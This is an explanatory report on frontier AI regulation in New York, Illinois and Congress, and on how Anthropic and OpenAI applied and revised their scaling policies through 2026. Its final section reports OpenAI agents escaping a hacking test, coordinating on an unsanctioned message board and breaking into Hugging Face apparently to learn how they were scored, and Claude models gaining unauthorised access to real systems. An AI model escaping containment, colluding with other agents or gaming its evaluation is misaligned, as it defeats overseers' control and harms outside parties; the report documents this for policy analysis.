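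The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but narrowed the definition of an incident. The original bill defined an incident much as SB 1047 had, so a critical failure of a model's controls could count even if nobody was hurt. The final law uses the definition in SB 53. California officials judged that that definition did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so New York's shorter deadline might not have applied either.

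In other respects, the final law is stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe only its approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can require further reports by regulation. A company's summaries of risks from internal use are due quarterly unless the office approves another schedule. Large developers must register with the office to develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

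New York's lawmakers cited the companies' own policies as a reason to legislate. They found that publishing a framework had become a voluntary "industry best practice" among the major developers, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that companies' policies would encourage legislation.

Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that New York's AI oversight office had hired a deputy director, its first full-time employee. Registration opened in November, and the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Hochul has said the state could look into requiring a "kill switch". The office would probably need a new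 law to impose one, since its express powers to add requirements concern reporting and publication.

### What follows a bad audit in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of its duties repeat those in the California and New York laws. The main addition is an annual audit. The audit requirement and the duty to have a framework both take effect on 1 January 2028.

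The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models. It can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

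Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published the required framework, followed it, issued its reports and avoided misleading statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's capability thresholds are low enough or its safeguards strong enough. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits test companies against "their own standards".

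If an auditor finds that a company released a model without a safeguard that its framework required, the auditor must describe and explain the lapse and make any recommendations for preventing another. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It does not have to withdraw the model or accept the recommendations. An unfavorable audit does not itself carry a fine, but breaking the framework is a violation, so the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million if the company had broken the law before. Refusing to have an audit carries the same penalties.

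A company that had deleted the safeguard from its framework before the release could pass the audit. The Illinois law therefore has the same weakness as SB 53, but makes a broken promise much easier to detect. California had no independent auditor to examine OpenAI's internal evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas under the Illinois law an auditor would have to judge whether the company had complied.

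The Illinois requirement goes beyond what most companies do voluntarily. Most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues studied had no provisions even for internal audits. Anthropic has come closest by committing to outside reviews of its procedures, but a company can drop a voluntary commitment, while it would remain bound by the Illinois requirement unless the state changed the law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work.

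Advocates also sought audits in California and New York but failed to get them into either law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. MultiState expects the delay until 2028 to give auditors time to build expertise. The delay also means nobody yet knows how demanding the audits will be.

Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for the rest of the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

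### A federal reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

The federal government had acted before any of these states. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order did not require them to act on the results, even if the tests found a dangerous capability.

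In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI innovation. Biden's order is no longer in force, but all three states use its threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

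### Trading state law for a federal standard

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety standard to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to reduce states' federal broadband funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's relied on the courts and financial pressure. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, according to Axios' *N.Y.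 Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and Illinois passed its law the following summer. Hochul has since called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility", while a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already suggested federal policies that might accompany limits on state laws. In March 2025, in its submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and proposed that companies cooperate with the government voluntarily. This would have left scaling policies voluntary throughout the country. In a *New York Times* essay that June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed the ten-year ban and argued for a national transparency standard, which could then replace state laws. His proposal would have required companies to publish their scaling policies,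 but might have prevented any state from going further.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put a version of this exchange into a draft law, the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (wording from Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

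The draft bill's sponsors, one from each party, explicitly offered a transparency law with audits in return for overriding state law. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

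The Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 a week earlier. If Congress had enacted the draft that summer, the freeze would probably have covered the date the state's audits begin. Developers would still have faced federal audits, more frequent than the state's, but Illinois could not have strengthened its own requirements if the federal ones proved weak. SB 315 already lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law includes audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. New York allows a federal substitute only for its rules on reporting incidents.

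By September the terms had become much stricter. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft under which developers would owe a duty of care and the federal government could block unsafe models before their release. It too would override state AI laws. The draft would replace the states' transparency laws with a national law close to SB 1047, the kind of rule that governors had rejected in California and New York.

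Other proposals were before Congress. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that a House bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier models. The same month, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, which revived another part of SB 1047. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

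Legislators were more willing to regulate after that summer's incidents, but they ran out of time before the November elections. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that the chance to regulate had essentially gone. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the vote.

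### A proposed ban and Trump's change of tone

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As the article's title indicates, the magazine objects that the ban would cover systems already in use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban had become law by early December.

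Unlike a scaling policy, the Sanders and Casar proposal would pause advanced development by law, without waiting for a company to find that it had crossed its own threshold. This is closer to the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023 than to anything METR proposed.

In September Trump dismissed the worst warnings about AI as a "hoax", but he softened his tone that autumn. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Early in November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that, although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He had become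 more willing to acknowledge the risks, but none of these statements imposed a duty on developers. They also leave it doubtful that he would sign a law like the Senate draft, even if it gave him the power over state laws that he has wanted since 2025.

### Marks for the United States

As of early December 2026, the prediction that governments would make scaling policies mandatory for all developers has partly come true in three states and failed at the federal level. By January 2028, all three states will require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The laws could also apply to companies that ignored the Seoul process. Alibaba, for example, earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would need a framework if it trained a model above the threshold and that model operated in New York. But the laws exempt developers with less revenue than that from this duty, and they let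 large developers decide what their own frameworks require.

The United States has still only partly succeeded in making law stricter than company policy. Illinois requires outside verification that most developers had not promised, but no state requires a safeguard or a halt beyond what the leading companies have committed to.

New York's record also weakens one defence of Karnofsky's prediction, that strict rules failed because support for them was weak. In New York, as in California, majorities in both houses voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but the ban did not get past the governor. Weak support in the legislature was therefore not the main obstacle in either state.

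The federal mark could change quickly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains will leave the mix of state laws in place for now but may lead to a federal standard. The House draft would make frameworks mandatory nationwide and stop states from strengthening their own requirements for three years. The Senate draft would let the government block a release that a company had judged safe under its own policy, which no US law allowed in 2026.

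## Thresholds crossed, and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

No American law in force in December 2026 set a level of danger at which a developer had to stop. Companies set that level in their own scaling policies and decided for themselves what to do when a model came close to it. Anthropic faced that decision in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the duty to stop from its policy.

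### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons, but it had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help. Its models now passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. These results did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about biology without being much help in a laboratory. Anthropic later called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said it had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

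Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, wrote in February 2026 that after more than nine months the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's 2023 example had assumed that tests would show when a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols. In practice, there was a long period when tests could no longer show that the risk was low but did not show that it was high.

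The safeguards had two aims, preventing misuse and preventing theft of the model's weights. Against misuse, Anthropic had published a plan with four layers in October 2024:

- Access controls, which allow looser settings only for users the company has vetted.
- Classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous content.
- Slower monitoring of finished answers, in which a cheap model might pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
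- Rapid repairs when someone finds a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

Karnofsky wrote that the company concentrated on a few measures against theft, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so stealing them under such a limit takes a long time, which makes the thief easier to catch.

Anthropic judged that these safeguards were ready when the model was, so its policy did not require a pause. This is how the 2023 advocates had hoped a scaling policy would work. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects. Many teams with other priorities had to build the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get the partners who sold Claude on other platforms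 to run the same checks. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he thinks it proved that a policy could make a company do something difficult.

Anthropic had also relaxed the standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 31 March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 ready. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The list had already left out highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic now removed all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of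 a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but the timing leaves it unclear whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard on the release date.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained a model that needed it, but it activated the ASL-3 standard after training Claude Opus 4. Many of the security measures had been in place since at least October 2024, and the company could not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, so nobody can show that it broke the promise. However, security measures that start only at release don't protect a model's weights during training.

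### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's first High rating in biology was just as uncertain. In July 2025, the company treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Its first High model in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the release that led to the Midas Project's first complaint. OpenAI's framework allows the company to keep developing a High model with suitable security, so neither rating required a pause in training.

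OpenAI had promised to halt at the Critical threshold. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in its next model, Astra. In response it paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, also reported that the company was pausing work and slowing the model down.

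OpenAI did not conclude until 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold. The company explained in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence since August. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra에 대한* (2026), notes that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, and that a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

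Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but let only a small group of testers use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Franzen (2026) wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company presented it as probably the beginning of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated the same day, covers the model's use inside the company and includes outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

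OpenAI's duty to halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. In August the company had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it paused some work before the rule applied. When it announced the finding in September, it also set out the safeguards such a model needed. The duty to halt had therefore probably lapsed by the time the finding could trigger it. A company that specifies its safeguards before it confirms the danger never has to stop completely, which may be sensible if the safeguards are good. But OpenAI decides for itself when it has confirmed the danger and whether the safeguards are adequate.

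Even so, this appears to be the first time a developer suspended development work because of a threshold in its own scaling policy. The pause was partial and lasted less than four weeks. The company's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

### The pause wording from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic has changed both the duty to stop and the exceptions to it. The table follows the wording through the versions of the RSP.

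| Version | In force from | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals go ahead without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | 15 October 2024 | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | It may lower its safeguards if a rival has passed a threshold or is about to |
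| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Anthropic delays its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | It may continue |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April 2026 | As in 3.0, but Anthropic adds that it may pause in other cases | It may continue |

Version 2.0 kept the commitment to pause but changed how Anthropic would detect danger. The company raised the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the rule that a warning should come at one-sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute, since nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely. A model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own no longer automatically triggered ASL-3, only further tests.

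Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also now had to make a positive case that a model was far from each threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. The company admitted that it had not fully kept to version 1. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without letting the model reason step by step, which can make a model look weaker than it is. These lapses were small, and METR had hoped companies would learn in public by disclosing such things.

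Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" that applied if the safeguards were not ready. If Anthropic could not secure a model, it would not train any equally or more capable model until its security was good enough. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

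But the escape clause had become much broader. In version 1 Anthropic had ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse, but under version 2 a single careless rival could be enough for Anthropic to use the clause. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. These requirements kept some of the openness METR had wanted in 2023, but Anthropic no longer had to treat the clause as a last resort.

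### What replaced the commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite, which the company justified as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

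The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following these recommendations.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
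| Helping expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that companies or governments rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
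| Automating research in fields such as AI, energy or weapons | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, examine models for dangerous goals and publish the findings | Show that neither leading states nor the company's own chief executive could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but it does not promise to meet those for new weapons or automated research. For new weapons, it recommends security for model weights roughly equal to level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 4 is meant to resist most attacks by the most capable states. For automated research, Anthropic promises only to explore ways of reaching unprecedented security. It could therefore carry out its entire plan and still fall short of what it considers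 safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both limited to models that could greatly accelerate research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk, and if Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

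Suppose Anthropic builds a model of this kind while a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic does not have a secure lead, and not all its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither promise applies and it may continue. The company gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic warns that even where one of the promises might apply, it will often lack the information to know.

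The rewrite added two regular publications. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and public policy, and grades its own progress. These are not firm commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it. One goal was to have an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This counts in the Roadmap's favour, but Anthropic selects goals it thinks it can achieve, and missing one does not delay a model.

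Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains how dangerous its models are, how its safeguards work and why it considers the remaining risk worth taking. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. In that case Anthropic must compare its models with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The public can therefore learn more about a decision to go ahead from a Risk Report than it could under the old policy, although the report does not prevent the decision.

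### Four revisions by July 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the current version on 2 December. Since version 3.1, the company has stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In version 3.4, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even where its promises to delay do not apply. Anthropic called the addition a clarification, which is accurate because a company can pause without a policy that allows it. Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November, when it paused general releases of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

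The threshold for automated AI research has changed more. In February it applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if overall AI progress reaches twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

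In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

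In July Anthropic also said that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other causes slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would be steady. The company wants to detect runaway self-improvement. But both of its remaining promises to delay depend on this threshold, as does its duty to have outsiders review a heavily redacted Risk Report, so Anthropic could automate a large part of its research without triggering any of these commitments.

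Anthropic has strengthened oversight of its Risk Reports in one way and weakened it in another. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Since July Anthropic has had to show the complete report to only 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it, and they still receive a lightly redacted version. The company cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth as reasons for the change.

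### Why Anthropic changed course

In its February self-assessment, Anthropic credited the old policy with strengthening its own safeguards and encouraging other companies to adopt similar standards. But the thresholds had done little to build agreement about the risks. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors of the danger. Because the tests were ambiguous, its case was weak. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

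The remaining difficulty was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels of danger. RAND's highest level of security, which is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible" according to RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. It instead rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

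The ambiguity of the tests explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other people. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own promise, because the company faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and applied the safeguards anyway. The argument about unattainable safeguards is stronger. But Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone, and that it had hoped governments would help by then. The old policy required it to stop if that help did not come.

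Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause by one company to make it look alarmist and to help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

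Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of risk. If staff found that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would face consequences that he considered dire for both Anthropic and the world, so staff were under constant pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. He expected the new Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome finding would carry no automatic penalty.

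Anthropic's statements that month give this some support. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic added that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Karnofsky denied that a sudden danger had prompted the change, which he had wanted much sooner. He had led the rewriting of the policy and had a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife.

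### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Some critics had long treated the RSP as binding because, they said, Anthropic's staff had told them to. One recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as tying the company to the mast, like Odysseus. When this critic accused Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to advance the state of AI, the employees replied that any such promise had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment and people should hold the company to it.

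Karnofsky responded to such complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and could not recall hearing such promises himself. One reader accepted that Karnofsky's own comments had been consistent over the years. The private conversations cannot be checked, but they are not needed to settle the point. Anthropic wrote in the introduction to version 3.0 that the previous policy had committed it to reducing risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund likewise describe version 1 as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky called the commitments "implied", which is hard to reconcile with either description.

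People also disagreed about whether a company can commit itself in a document it can rewrite. Hubinger maintained that the RSP had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that he had never claimed the text could not change. A critic replied that the text had always omitted the condition that mattered, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still favor a pause when the time came. If they did not, they could change the policy. The critic thought Anthropic should have presented the RSP as a statement of its current intentions.

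Both are partly right. The RSP described the conditions for a pause in more detail than most companies' policies, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend it. But people rely on a promise because it is supposed to be kept even when that becomes hard. Anthropic removed this one when its leaders thought the thresholds that would make it hard to keep might be two years away.

Anthropic also defended the change by describing the RSP as a "living document". Readers objected that they had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the link between a dangerous capability and a duty to wait, which many of them saw as the point of the policy. One added that people had relied on the policy when making career decisions. Karnofsky answered that in his experience the first version of anything new changes fundamentally, and that he would never have agreed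 that only the details of the RSP would change. This explains why he was not surprised, but Anthropic had not explicitly warned readers to expect fundamental changes.

Another suggestion was to keep the old policy and use the escape clause if needed. Anthropic would then have had to identify the threat from its rivals and admit that its own models added to the danger. Karnofsky leaned against this, though he granted that it would not obviously have been wrong. He thought staff needed to know whether to prepare for safeguards that would make the risk very low or for goals they could reach, and that preparing for unachievable safeguards was already distorting their work. His argument supports changing the company's internal plans early, but it is a less convincing reason to drop the duty to declare an emergency before going ahead.

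Critics also feared the effect on other companies. One argued that if no developer has to show its models are safe before releasing them, skipping this step becomes standard practice. Another said that Anthropic, in making recommendations to the industry, was like a meat-eater preaching veganism. Karnofsky replied that companies were not planning to pause alone, regardless of their policies, and that regulators were better off knowing this. If he was right about the companies, the pause commitments of 2023 had falsely reassured governments for more than two years.

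### Karnofsky's claim and the texts of 2023

In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of scaling policies. He described the goals as pushing companies to improve their safeguards, trying out practices that regulators could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. He argued that a company's promises did not have to be unbreakable, because fear of embarrassment might be enough to make it work on its safeguards.

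His writing from 2023 supports him. In *We're Not Ready* he valued scaling policies mainly as a route to regulation, and METR and Christiano did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough either. None of them predicted that a company would voluntarily stop for long while its rivals carried on.

The claim is less accurate about the movement as a whole. METR listed readiness to pause as one of the five components of a good policy, and Hubinger presented RSPs as "pauses done right". Karnofsky himself wrote in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that companies would delay development or deployment if safeguards would not otherwise be ready in time, although he suggested an escape clause in the same paper.

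METR and Karnofsky also wanted a careful company to have a way out if its rivals did not stop, but Anthropic's first policy offered almost none. Karnofsky's account of his own goals is therefore fair, but it does not describe what Anthropic had promised. He partly conceded this when he said he wished the original RSP had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

### Mark for pauses, spring 2026

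As of spring 2026, the prediction about pauses had failed. No developer was known to have stopped training because its safeguards fell short of what a threshold required, and Anthropic, which had made the best-known promise to do so, had rewritten its policy so that it no longer required a pause in the case that mattered most.

Up to February 2026, the companies' conduct was defensible, except for the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready by its own judgement, and OpenAI's High ratings did not require it to halt development, so one could argue that the prediction had not yet been tested. It still failed at Anthropic, because the company foresaw a threshold that it could not meet in time and changed the rule instead of preparing to stop. OpenAI's partial pause in August and the decisions to hold back models that autumn came after the date of this mark.

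## Releases held back in 2026 and the calls to slow development

From spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld finished models and suspended parts of their training. They also asked governments to help slow the whole industry. Whether this matches what advocates of scaling policies predicted in 2023 depends on what each company stopped and why.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave access only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Mowshowitz, the only earlier model to start without any public release was OpenAI's GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless.

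Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its RSP, although it looks like the release hold METR described in 2023. Version 3.0 of the RSP, then weeks old, set out plans for weapons, sabotage and automated research. It had no plan or threshold for help with cyberattacks, the first danger serious enough to keep a Claude model off the market.

Within months Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. It kept Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, for vetted partners. The hold therefore ended as a release hold should, with the public getting the capability only once Anthropic thought it had protections in place.

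Development continued in the meantime. The company's August risk report, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, described two more internal models. One was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and the other was somewhat more capable and for internal use only. A company can still use a model it keeps internal to help build the next one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, it seems mainly to learn how OpenAI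 scored the test. Redwood Research, another outside group that OpenAI brought in, also saw an attempt to get higher scores rather than a longer-term scheme, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a third party's test environment was left connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

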